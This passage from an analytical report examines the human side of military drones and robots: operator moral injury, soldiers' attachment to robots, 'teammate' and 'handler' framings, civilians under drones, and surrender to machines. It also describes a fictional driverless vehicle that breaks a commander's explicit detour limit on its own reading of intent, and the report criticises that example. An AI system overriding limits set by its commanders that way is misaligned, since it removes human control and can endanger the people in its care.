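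None of these figures measures the rate of moral injury, the lasting distress of doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. A person can have it without the fear and flashbacks typical of PTSD. *Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), a review by the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness for the US Army, called the risk to drone operators notable but gave no rate. It found little research of any kind, mostly from the Air Force and much of it based on self-reports.

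### Would supervisors of autonomous weapons feel less guilt?

A drone crew may follow one person for days, fire the missile and then watch the aftermath, whereas someone supervising an autonomous weapon may see hundreds of targets for a few seconds each and take no action when it fires. Rates of mental health problems in one job therefore poorly predict rates in the other.

Less control could reduce guilt. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when a machine helped them, and in the 2019 survey people who did not feel they shared responsibility for a bystander's death were less likely to have PTSD symptoms. These results suggest that a supervisor might be better protected than a Reaper pilot. However, the cadets rated imaginary decisions within minutes, whereas moral injury can develop over years as people learn more about what happened.

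Less control could also make guilt worse. Kirkpatrick told Campbell that moral injury might come from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". Similarly, the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness lists among sources of stress the inability to influence events once someone has authorised them. A supervisor who sees a weapon attacking the wrong vehicle and reaches the switch a second too late to prevent a death may keep wondering whether she could have been faster, even if an inquiry decides that nobody could.

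The result in *Split-Second Decisions* suggests that an operator's sense of responsibility may change after the machine makes a mistake. She may feel little responsibility while approving targets and a great deal after learning that one was a school. If so, low responsibility ratings during routine work would not be good evidence that she will avoid mental health problems later. Kirkpatrick considers it an open question whether AI increases moral injury.

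### Chaplains and Congress prepare

Although the question remains unanswered, the US Army has begun preparing its chaplains. In early September 2026, some chaplains serving in Europe and Africa attended a conference on the moral and spiritual effects of AI in military missions. According to Campbell, they discussed how automation might leave troops less time to think about the morality of their actions, and the dissociation that pilots can feel when flying first-person-view drones, which they steer using video from an onboard camera. The conference was small, and experts told Campbell that such work would have to grow considerably.

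Chaplains are a sensible choice for counselling operators because soldiers can speak to them in confidence, which matters if operators avoid doctors for fear of losing their jobs. A U.S. Army article proposes that chaplains also serve as AI ethicists who would assess systems and help design them. Chaplains are used to counselling distressed operators, but they would need human factors training, or a colleague who has it, to judge whether a console gives an operator enough time to stop an attack.

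Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to study drone crews' mental health. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the study will cover moral injury and burnout as well as PTSD, depression and anxiety. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that it will include people who analyse combat images or assess targets, and will compare rates of these conditions with those among conventional combat aircrew and troops deployed in non-combat flying roles. Including analysts makes the study more relevant to people who use software like Maven. But analysts may differ from pilots in their hours, rank and exposure to violent images, so comparing job titles will not isolate the effect of control unless the researchers also record how much of each decision a person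 made.

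## Do soldiers treat machines as tools or as teammates?

Soldiers mostly describe their robots as tools, even when they name them, talk to them and feel sad when they lose one. The best evidence comes from people who steered their robots by remote control, so it may not apply to autonomous machines. People also disagree about whether armed forces should encourage soldiers to see autonomous machines as teammates.

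### Bomb-disposal crews and their robots

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists (22 of them men) who had served for 13 years on average. They used robots to inspect and take apart bombs from a safe distance. Carpenter asked them in a questionnaire what a robot was, and every answer included a word such as "tool", "device", "machine" or "mechanical".

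Many of them then told stories that didn't fit this definition well. A soldier whom Carpenter calls Brady named his robot Elly and coaxed it aloud while it pulled explosives apart. On another team, three men slept in their truck with the robot between them, and the youngest named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle. When a bomb destroyed one airman's robot, a sign appeared outside his unit with his name and the words "Why did you kill me?" The colleague who described the sign said that losing a robot brought a real sense of loss, but nowhere near what people felt over a wounded friend.

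Carpenter calls this mixture the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". The specialists knew the robot was a machine but hadn't settled on how to behave towards it. Some treated it like a pet or a mascot. Others felt it was part of themselves, and one said you could recognise an operator's attitudes from how the robot worked. An operator who sees the robot as an extension of his own hands is attached to it, but not as a teammate.

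Soldiers took care of their robots partly out of self-preservation. An Army sergeant kept his robot, Fido, clean and charged because if anything happened to it, he would have to approach the bomb himself. A Navy specialist who lost a robot remembered feeling angry, a little melancholy, and generally happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team. He also said that his younger team had named its robots and his older one had not. Another soldier said that if his team felt anything towards its robots, it was mostly anger and frustration, because radio contact kept dropping.

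Carpenter reports that danger to the robot did not affect the specialists' decisions. When she asked Brady whether it affected his, he answered "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, but he disliked losing one he had used for months, because each robot's controls had quirks and he would have to learn a new set.

This is reassuring about the extreme case of choosing between a robot and a human life. Attachment is more likely to influence smaller choices, such as taking ten extra minutes to approach a bomb in a way that spares the robot while the team waits in the open. Interviews are a poor way to detect this influence, since a professional may not notice it or want to admit it. Carpenter writes that she learned more about feelings than about decisions, and she recommends further research. The headline of PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes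 on the battlefield* (2013) is a reasonable hypothesis, but her interviews didn't find such an effect.

The sample was also small, and Carpenter recruited partly through social networks and military contacts. Her recruitment notices excluded people who had worked only with drones or fully autonomous robots.

The best-known story of someone risking his life for a robot comes from the press. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, repeats two anecdotes from a 2009 article. In one, a bomb-disposal soldier with tears in his eyes asked a repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. In the other, a soldier ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Wood doesn't give a reason for the run. The soldier may have been fond of the robot, or he may have needed it for the next bomb.

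### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian units lose robots far more often than Carpenter's specialists did, and their commanders talk about the losses in similar terms. In ArmyInform's *Human life is more important than a piece of metal* (2026), a commander, Pavlo, describes a robot that fell into a dam while evacuating a wounded man. The robot cost about a million hryvnias, or a little over $20,000. Soldiers from another position picked the man up and moved him on. Pavlo says that losing a vehicle hurts "when you put your soul into it", but that a life matters more.

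Another commander, known as Witcher, counts each lost robot as a life saved. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers*, his unit had completed more than 500 missions and lost 38 robots, about one for every 13 missions, and he said those losses meant "38 living people". The comparison is rhetorical, because a person on the same route might have survived, and commanders probably send robots on journeys they would never order a person to make. But it shows how he wants his soldiers to think of the machines.

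In Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline*, Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade calls its robots "brothers-in-arms" and says it does not leave damaged ones behind. Soldiers accept danger to recover them, since the work can take them through areas under constant enemy observation and fire. The brigade also says that robots are expensive and that a repaired one can go back to carrying supplies and wounded soldiers. Armies have long recovered damaged tanks under fire for the same practical reasons.

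The brigade's video was publicity, so its language is weak evidence of what the recovery crews felt. A better test would be whether soldiers take greater risks for a robot they have had for six months than for an identical one that arrived yesterday. Even if they did, Brady's answer suggests the reason could be that a familiar robot is easier to use.

One Ukrainian company is building a robot to fetch other robots that are stuck or damaged, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*. Such a robot would keep the practical benefit of recovery and remove most of the danger to people. It would also give a commander an easy way to find out how much of the urge to recover robots came from their value.

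In August 2026, a Russian drone disabled a robot that was on its way to two badly wounded soldiers. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, then rescued the men himself, driving in without body armour in an unarmoured pickup truck. All these accounts come from commanders and official channels that chose what to publish, and a soldier who had endangered his crew for a robot would probably not volunteer the story.

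### Anthropomorphism and its costs

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as loyalty or intention, to things that are not human. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) applies a psychological theory that people do this more when they understand people much better than they understand the thing in front of them, when they need to predict what it will do, and when they are lonely. Soldiers who depend on an unfamiliar machine far from home meet all three conditions, and loneliness may help explain the case of the robot called Danielle.

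One risk of treating a machine as a teammate is that soldiers will expect the wrong things of it. *Meaningful human command*, a 2026 paper by Hepworth and colleagues, gives the invented example of a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant unless instructed otherwise, because a quirk in its programming gives too much weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with her. This mistake could do harm if someone relied on it. For example, a soldier who believes the vehicle is loyal might expect it to stay with the sergeant if she were wounded, although nothing in its software concerns her welfare.

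The specialists Carpenter studied mostly avoided this mistake. They used names and pronouns for their robots, but they did not judge a robot's abilities as they would a person's. Several distrusted their robots because the machines broke down so often. Perhaps the frequent breakdowns helped them avoid the mistake, in which case a more reliable machine would be easier to misunderstand.

Overtrust is another worry. Johnson argues that people who see a machine as intelligent may leave too much of the work to it. The evidence that human likeness causes this is weak, since Holbrook's participants deferred to a text box almost as often as to a humanoid. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, also mentions that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Hardly anyone thinks of brakes as a person, so people can become complacent about a machine without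 anthropomorphising it, and removing names and faces from military systems might achieve very little.

The last drawback is reluctance to lose the machine. Johnson suggests that soldiers might come to think their AI "teammates" deserve more protection than enemy soldiers do. An operator who thought this might shoot someone to save a robot. Johnson concedes in a footnote that soldiers already put their human comrades ahead of the enemy, and that this preference is much easier to defend.

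Johnson admits that the evidence linking anthropomorphism to riskier behaviour is "anecdotal", and he does not think it justifies banning human-like designs. Most of his evidence comes from civilian research. His 2024 article also reports that during the pandemic, people who felt lonely, anxious or afraid accepted more contact with chatbots and grew closer to them. As military machines begin to hold conversations, the chatbot studies may become a better guide than Carpenter's interviews about bomb-disposal robots, which do not reply.

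### What cadets say they would accept

In surveys, researchers ask about machines that soldiers have not yet used. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) asked US military cadets about "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines, and "minotaur" teams, in which machines direct people. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team.

That summary gives the direction of the preference but not its size, so it is unclear whether most cadets would refuse to serve under a machine or would accept either arrangement. The result also has an obvious explanation that has little to do with technology, since cadets are training to lead and serving under a machine would be a demotion for them.

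Hepworth and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that reliability affects trust. They also cite Galliott and Wyatt, who have studied the attitudes of Australian officer cadets, as evidence that trust depends on where and how a system will operate. If so, answers to a question about "autonomous weapons" in general are hard to interpret, because one cadet may picture a driverless supply truck and another a drone that chooses its own targets. The two cadets may give opposite answers even if they agree about both machines.

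Survey approval also predicts behaviour poorly. Soldiers rarely choose what they deploy with, so a cadet who objects to a machine may have to serve beside it anyway. Even a cadet who approves of it may switch it off at the first error. People can also end up in a minotaur team without noticing. If a battle manager has a minute to act and approves whatever plan is at the top of the software's list, the manager is formally in charge, but the software is doing most of the directing. The Belgian cadets who followed an AI's wrong advice on bombing might well have said in a survey that they would never take orders from a computer.

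Researchers could measure behaviour more directly by giving units a real choice during an exercise. For example, a platoon leader could decide each morning whether to send a crewed or a driverless truck, and researchers could count the choices before and after a breakdown. The exercise would not reproduce the fear of death, but the leader's choice would have consequences for the unit.

### The argument over "teammate"

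The US National Academies committee that set out 57 research objectives saw value in treating a person and an AI system as a team, provided the person has authority. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) argues for the idea more fully. Joseph Lyons is the US Air Force researcher who tested fighter pilots with an erratic drone.

As their main example, Lyons and colleagues compare an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot's life depends on the autopilot, but he treats it as one of the aircraft's controls because it does a narrow job that he can easily check. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a human wingman. He would want to know whether it understood the threats as he did and whether it would help him when he needed it. Lyons and colleagues argue that people evolved to settle such questions through cooperation,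 and that a machine designed to fit those habits will work with people more smoothly.

The design advice that follows is sensible. The machine should make its goals clear, share an understanding of the task with the people around it, and offer information before anyone asks. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, people followed a route planner's advice twice as often when it displayed the reason for redirecting a drone. But a designer can add that display to a tool without calling it a teammate.

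Lyons and colleagues also quote a definition of autonomy as technology that can work with people as a teammate. This definition makes every autonomous machine a teammate, so no experiment could show otherwise. Their examples are more helpful because they show that a machine's independence and its social appeal are separate, and that a designer can increase one without the other. People can respond socially to a robotic toy seal that has no autonomy, and a warehouse cart can choose its own goals without anyone feeling sociable towards it.

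Critics object that a machine has nothing at stake, because it cannot die, grieve or face a court-martial and does not care whether the mission succeeds. This objection leaves out what human teammates expect of one another. The specialists Carpenter interviewed called one another family and expected every member of a team to question the plan. One of them approved of a school that expelled weak students, because a weak colleague could get a friend killed. Carpenter found that these expectations seldom carried over to the robots, although one man said a robot could "almost" become a team member.

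Calling a weapon a "teammate" may also distract the people who write the rules. Johnson quotes the Defense Science Board's 2012 warning that treating uncrewed systems as if they could reason about morality draws attention away from proper rules of engagement. The word makes it easier to focus on whether the weapon behaved well and overlook who set its limits.

Defenders of the term "teammate" can reply that people already talk about teams whose members have unequal stakes, such as a soldier and a dog. This is a fair point, and it means the dispute is partly about what the word "team" means. But the label may also change what people do, which an experiment could test. Two groups would get the same machine with the same display, described as a tool to one group and a teammate to the other. The experimenter would then compare how often each group catches the machine's errors and how readily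 each sacrifices it. If the groups behaved alike, the dispute would matter much less than its participants think.

### A handler and an animal

Wood, a philosopher, proposes that soldiers should act as handlers of an opaque AI system, rather than as its users or equals. A dog handler cannot see into the dog's mind and does not need to, having trained with it for months and learned to sense when it is likely to misbehave. The handler also decides when to let it off the leash. In Wood's view, trust in an AI system should likewise rest more on familiarity than on explanations of how it works.

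The proposal covers the system's whole life:

1. Handlers join in while engineers train the system. They see its data and its mistakes, and they try to trick or break it.
2. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe and lawful to use the system, can halt a strike, and answers for what the system does.
3. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians to find faults and has a say in any retraining.

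The part about training is the most valuable. Armed forces usually hand soldiers a finished product, so the soldiers first discover its weaknesses in an exercise or a battle. Someone who has spent weeks trying to fool an image-recognition model will know its weaknesses, such as failing on snow or on vehicles under netting.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with animals has limits. Networked software can spread one mistake across many weapons, whereas a dog's mistakes are its own. Its failures also come from bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, not from fear or frenzy as a dog's do. A handler who grows attached to a machine may refuse to sacrifice it, which would defeat its purpose. Wood suggests moving the same AI program to a new vehicle when the old one is destroyed, so that the handler loses only the hardware.

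People have had thousands of years to learn the signs of fear in a dog, but an AI model that is about to mistake a lorry for a launcher may look exactly as it does when it is right. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity with a pet does not always make its owner good at predicting its behaviour, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. An overnight software update could also make a handler's instincts wrong without anyone noticing. The handler approach suits a small number of specialists, but Maven's users cannot all help to train the system.

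If the handler were made responsible, investigators would know whom to hold accountable, but that person would not always be at fault. If a supplier's faulty data caused the error, the handler could become what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

Wood also argues that handlers should see the system as a collaborator, whether or not it really is one, because people who think of it as a hammer will be careless. He wants handlers to feel enough camaraderie to be attentive, but not so much that they cannot send the machine to its destruction. He accepts that trainers will always struggle to find this balance.

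He offers only a sketch, with no plan for measuring whether it works, but his argument implies a test. He writes that what matters is that handlers can predict the situations in which the system will go wrong, so researchers could ask them to predict its errors before each trial. Suppose a system fails in 10 of 100 trials. A handler who predicts 12 failures and is right about 8 of them knows the system well. One who predicts failure in all 100 trials catches every error but would never have reason to use the system. Researchers could also compare handlers who helped train the system with soldiers who received it already trained, to see whether familiarity is worth the months it takes.

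### Command in place of control

Under "mission command", a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result required and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In their 2026 paper, Hepworth and colleagues propose extending this approach from people to machines, and call the result "meaningful human command". Devitt had introduced the phrase in a 2023 paper, but used it for instructions written in advance, like a patient's directives about future medical care.

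The rival idea is meaningful human control, in which a person watches the machine and can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it depends on a radio link the enemy will try to break.

A fictional rescue illustrates the alternative. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery, stay concealed, and report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier. When contact returns, the commander approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

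The story clearly shows what the model requires, but it settles the hard question by having the vehicle guess correctly. Commanders often set limits for reasons they don't explain. If this commander had known that friendly artillery was about to fire on the area beside the track, the vehicle would have killed the patient by reasoning the same way. A human driver might make the same mistake, but might also wonder why the limit was so strict.

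Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have confidence in a vehicle but not the mutual trust they would have with a soldier, because the vehicle doesn't trust anyone. They are more optimistic about the other principles of mission command. In 2020, Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could share understanding, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They base this partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a fictional rescue they wrote themselves, which is not evidence.

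Both assessments also say that machines are capable of "risk acceptance". A machine can calculate risk, but in the story the wounded soldier bears it. Changing "teammate" to "subordinate" therefore does not answer the critics' point about stakes. The suggestion that robots should have the equivalent of a rank does not answer it either. Hepworth and colleagues say the rank is not meant to humanise robots, but soldiers who already name their robots will probably use it that way.

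Researchers who study shared understanding have measured only the human side, usually with questionnaires about what people think the machine is doing. Hepworth and colleagues' most useful proposal is to also measure whether the machine has understood the commander, though nobody has yet properly defined what that means. In the paper's story, the vehicle repeats its orders back before it leaves, as a soldier would. This is a weak test, because software can repeat an order accurately and still apply it badly. A stronger test would present the machine with blocked roads, lost radio links and conflicting instructions, and compare its choices with what the commander, asked separately, would have allowed.

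## How do civilians and enemy soldiers respond to these machines?

Civilians and enemy soldiers have to react to military machines without any training, and they cannot choose whether to depend on them. Nearly all the evidence about their reactions comes from remotely controlled drones and robots, so it applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) notes that armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Few civilians have therefore faced one, but the ICRC warns that these limits on targets and locations are loosening.

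### Civilians under drones in Pakistan

The most detailed study is *Living Under Drones* (2012), by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law. The United States had been attacking suspected militants in northwest Pakistan with remotely piloted drones since 2004. The researchers interviewed more than 130 people, including 69 who had seen drones or strikes in North Waziristan, been injured, or lost relatives.

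Interviewees described sleeping badly, losing their appetite and running indoors when they heard a drone. One father compared drones to mosquitoes, because he could hear them even when he couldn't see them. Pakistani psychiatrists said they had treated patients for PTSD and for "anticipatory anxiety", a constant worry about the next attack. Other patients complained only of headaches, vomiting or back pain, and the psychiatrists learned about the drones by asking further questions. They explained that Pashtun custom discourages people from talking about emotional distress, so a questionnaire about fear might have missed these patients.

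Fear also kept some people away from funerals and tribal councils, because drones had attacked both, and led some parents to take their children out of school. After a strike, neighbours often waited half an hour or more before helping the wounded, because second missiles had killed rescuers. A health professional said one humanitarian organisation made its staff wait six hours. Faheem Qureshi, who survived a strike in 2009 as a teenager, believes he lived only because he walked out of the rubble by himself.

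The US had not published its criteria for some of these strikes, so civilians and militants both had to guess what would look suspicious from the air. Senior al-Qaeda members in Yemen told a reporter that they moved around as much as possible when they heard a drone, presumably to exploit the delay before its video reached the pilot. A pilot who sees someone running cannot easily tell an evading militant from a panicking civilian, so the presence of a drone may make innocent people look suspicious.

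The study cannot show how common these reactions were. The researchers could not enter North Waziristan, so interviewees made a long and dangerous journey to meet them. A legal charity that represents drone victims arranged most of the interviews with those directly affected, nearly all of whom were men. There was no comparison group, and the Taliban and the Pakistani army were also fighting in the area, so it is hard to say how much of the anxiety was due to drones. The delay in helping the wounded is easier to attribute to drones, because interviewees linked it directly to second missiles.

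### Gaza and Ukraine

Newer research covers Gaza and Ukraine, but the effect of drones is even harder to separate from everything else there. *Sleepless in Gaza* found that constant alertness, broken sleep and mothers' night-time vigilance were main themes in interviews with children and adults. The people it quotes mostly talk about bombs and explosions. A medical commentary, *Gaza*, notes that surveillance drones were constantly overhead before 2023, and that drones delivered explosives during the war and stayed during the ceasefire. It plausibly argues that their presence will hinder psychological recovery, but it did not measure this.

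*Examining terror management theory in Ukraine* looked at how air-raid alarms and explosions affect mental health. An alarm can mean a missile or a drone, so such a study can't isolate the fear of drones. Xue and colleagues cite a finding that 21.5 percent of Ukrainian troops who had been in combat had complex PTSD, a form of PTSD that also disrupts relationships and self-image. These soldiers had faced artillery and mines as well as drones, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of drones either. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that most studies concern drone operators and that evidence about people beneath the drones is limited.

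An autonomous weapon might cause much the same fear and loss of sleep, since people on the ground usually can't tell who or what is controlling an aircraft. How they act could depend on what they believe is controlling it. Someone who thinks a person is watching may wave or show empty hands, which would seem pointless to someone who thinks the machine recognises only the shape of a vehicle.

Civilians also sometimes approach these machines. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes two local cyclists who stopped and pulled the robot free with a rope. Such encounters may become more common, since Ukraine's ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October. The cyclists were helping their own army, but a robot that chose its own targets would have had to classify two strangers approaching with a rope as harmless.

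### Surrendering to a drone

International law forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but it has no definitive list of signals. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) explains that the most widely accepted signal is to put down weapons and raise both hands. A white flag is less clear, because it traditionally means a wish to negotiate, and several states reject it as a sign of surrender. The person surrendering is responsible for making the intention obvious.

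Soldiers have surrendered to drones since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island signalled to an American drone that was inspecting bomb damage. In November 2022, a video showed a Russian soldier surrendering to a drone in Ukraine, which Deccan Herald reported was unplanned. Ukraine then turned such surrenders into a procedure, and its General Staff had an instructional video ready by early December.

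Ukraine's Ministry of Defence instructs a soldier who wants to surrender to a drone to call a hotline, go to an agreed place and raise his hands when the drone appears. According to further details quoted in *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022), he should make "eye contact" with the drone, and its operator replies by moving it up and down a few metres. The drone then leads him at walking pace. If its battery runs low, he has to stay where he is until another drone arrives.

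A soldier who has never seen the video needs some other explanation. DroneXL (2023) reported that near Bakhmut in 2023, a Ukrainian operator wrote "Surrender follow the drone" in Russian on ration packaging and sent it by drone. A Ukrainian scout told Kyiv Post that operators can also "nod" or "shake" a drone's camera to answer questions. These exchanges work because the drone's human operator can improvise.

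### Ground robots and bigger operations

The surrender to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026 had a precedent. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, another robot was approaching a wrecked dugout when the Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. A drone's camera picked up the sign, and aerial drones led the two survivors to Ukrainian lines.

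This could easily have ended differently. The Russians had to find cardboard and something to write with before the robot reached them, the camera had to be pointing the right way, and the robot's operator had to learn in time what the drone had filmed.

An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different version of what seems to be the same operation. In that version, the robot broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) shows that the early reports came from the brigade, so there is no independent account to establish which version is correct. The difference matters for design because soldiers who hear a demand know that they can surrender, while the men with the cardboard had to hope that somebody was reading it.

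In the Lyman case, three soldiers approached an armed robot one at a time, took off their equipment and lay down, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated, despite the headline. Futurism's *Sir Render* says it uses AI to identify targets. These accounts are compatible if software picks out possible targets while a person drives the robot and decides whether to fire. In that case, the soldiers surrendered to a person through a camera, and the incident is not evidence that software can recognise a surrender.

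The video of the Lyman surrender comes from the robot's manufacturer, which had no reason to publish a failure. The same bias toward successes affects nearly all the Ukrainian evidence. Khomenko reports in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* that, according to Ukraine's defence minister, more than 100 Russians surrendered to drone units in the winter of 2026. Nobody has published the number who tried to surrender and died because an operator missed or misread the signal.

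Some soldiers trying to surrender apparently died because their own side understood the signal. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* describes a case from October 2025, and ArmyInform's *Russians attempted to kill their own soldiers who decided to surrender* (2026) reports a drone and artillery attack on a man who had followed a Ukrainian drone. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in publicising them. If they are accurate, surrendering soldiers face a dilemma, because Russian drone operators can also recognise a gesture that is clear enough for Ukrainian operators.

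Robots have since taken part in much larger operations. In October 2026, Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an offensive that included dropping armed, remotely controlled robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), who reported the claim in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify it. Prisoners in a Ukrainian video said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed more to their surrender than the robots did.

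*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that a month later, Ukraine attacked with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. A Russian who wanted to surrender would have had nobody there to search or protect him. Robots can do part of the work of taking prisoners. In January, Ukrainian special forces used one to carry a prisoner away from the front, according to *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026).

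### Which gestures will the machine recognise?

A frightened person facing a machine has to know which gestures it or its operator can recognise, and be able to make them. A wounded man may be unable to raise his arms, and someone in a dark trench may not know where the camera is. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to recognise surrender because their sensors give a poor picture of the world and the meaning of a signal depends on context.

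Jasutis and colleagues use a training exercise to show why context matters. Forty soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards a trench. When they are 50 metres away, 20 of them start to run. Those 20 may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. Jasutis and colleagues say it is relevant whether anyone had told the soldiers to walk slowly. A machine that cannot give instructions, or has no record of instructions given by someone else, would lack this information.

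*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces develop and use them. This argument is strong for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, because such a gun will rarely need to recognise surrender, but much weaker for an armed robot clearing a trench.

False surrenders make the problem harder. After Iraqis pretended to surrender and then ambushed US Marines in 2003, American soldiers became much more likely to shoot people who did not surrender in the expected way. Any gesture that reliably stopped a robot from firing would give an enemy a way to disable it. But if no soldiers are close behind it, a robot can safely wait longer than a soldier before firing, because a trick would destroy a machine rather than kill a person.

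Recognising a gesture of surrender also does not guarantee that the surrender will be accepted. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. A scholar whom Jasutis and colleagues quote called this advice "dogmatic and wrong".

### What researchers could study

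Military research agendas have mostly left out civilians and enemy soldiers. Ilachinski's questions for CNA and the seven research directions from Konaev and colleagues concern the people who use or command the machines. The mental health study that Congress ordered covers drone crews and analysts, but not the people they watch. Xue and colleagues, however, call for research on civilians and ground troops, and for validated ways to measure drone-related trauma in a community.

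Interviews are the obvious place to begin. In Pakistan, the researchers obtained informed consent, let people choose whether to give their names, and used pseudonyms for anyone who might be at risk. Future studies could add female interviewers and a comparison group from a nearby area with similar fighting but fewer drones. A ceasefire would be a good time to compare people's sleep on nights with and without drones, because fewer explosions would affect the results.

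Soldiers who have surrendered to a machine could explain what they thought it could see and how they chose to signal surrender. Researchers should interview them only after their release, because a prisoner may not feel able to refuse. The interviews would still include only soldiers whose surrender succeeded.

Simulations could show how people try to signal that they are harmless when no one has taught them how. Volunteers in virtual reality could meet an armed robot at the end of a street. Researchers would need to screen out people with relevant trauma and let anyone stop at any time. Volunteers would feel much less fear than people in a war, so the results would probably make the machine look better than it really is.

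Researchers could then use recordings of these volunteers to test operators and recognition software. Suppose 80 out of 100 volunteers make a gesture the software is designed to recognise, and it detects 90 percent of those gestures. The software would recognise only 72 of the 100 surrenders, yet the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. If the researchers had told all the volunteers to raise their hands, the test would have missed most of the 28 failures.

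The tests should include darkness, smoke, winter clothing and people who can move only one arm. Some volunteers should pretend to surrender, and others should do ordinary things that might look threatening, such as carrying a rope. Researchers should also check whether people understand the machine's reply, since a soldier who doesn't know that an up-and-down movement means "follow me" may run.

Armed forces already have some of the most useful evidence in their video archives. Independent reviewers could search strike footage for raised hands, dropped weapons and written signs, including cases where the operator fired anyway. This would put no volunteers in danger, but an army would have to release recordings of its own mistakes.

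## How can findings about people shape design and testing?

Findings about people affect a military machine only if somebody turns them into a requirement, a design choice or a test. Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video for missile launchers and recommends which to strike. An analyst checks each recommendation before a commander orders an attack. The tool and its figures are invented. Human factors specialists could change something different at each stage of its development.

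### From a task to a requirement

The work begins with task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and records what each step requires. Suppose the analyst needs 5 seconds to find the object on the screen, 15 to judge whether it is a launcher, 20 to find out how old the supporting intelligence is, and 10 to check a list of protected sites. Each recommendation then takes 50 seconds to check, so if the tool makes 100 an hour, checking them takes 83 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do. Before anyone writes any software, the army could decide to add a second analyst, slow the tool down, or have the screen show the age of the intelligence next to the image.

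Next, the army writes its requirements. A weak one would be "operators shall trust the system". Testers could check it with a questionnaire, but a tool that persuaded analysts to accept its mistakes would pass. A measurable replacement describes what people must be able to do, and under what conditions:

> In the fourth hour of a night shift, trained analysts who receive 50 recommendations an hour shall reject at least 90 percent of wrong recommendations and accept at least 95 percent of correct ones.

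The standard needs both percentages, because an analyst could meet the first by rejecting every recommendation and the second by accepting every one. The buyer can also use the numbers to work out how many errors it is agreeing to. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, each analyst sees an average of 2.5 wrong ones an hour and, at the minimum standard, approves one every four hours. With two analysts on duty, a wrong target reaches the commander every two hours on average. An army that finds this unacceptable can demand a higher catch rate or better software while the contract can still be changed.

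Other vague requirements can be rewritten in the same way:

| Weak requirement | Measurable replacement |
|---|---|
| The display shall be intuitive. | After two hours of training, nine out of ten analysts shall find the date of the newest image within 5 seconds. |
| A human shall remain in the loop. | Analysts wearing gloves shall be able to cancel a strike request within 3 seconds in 99 percent of attempts. |

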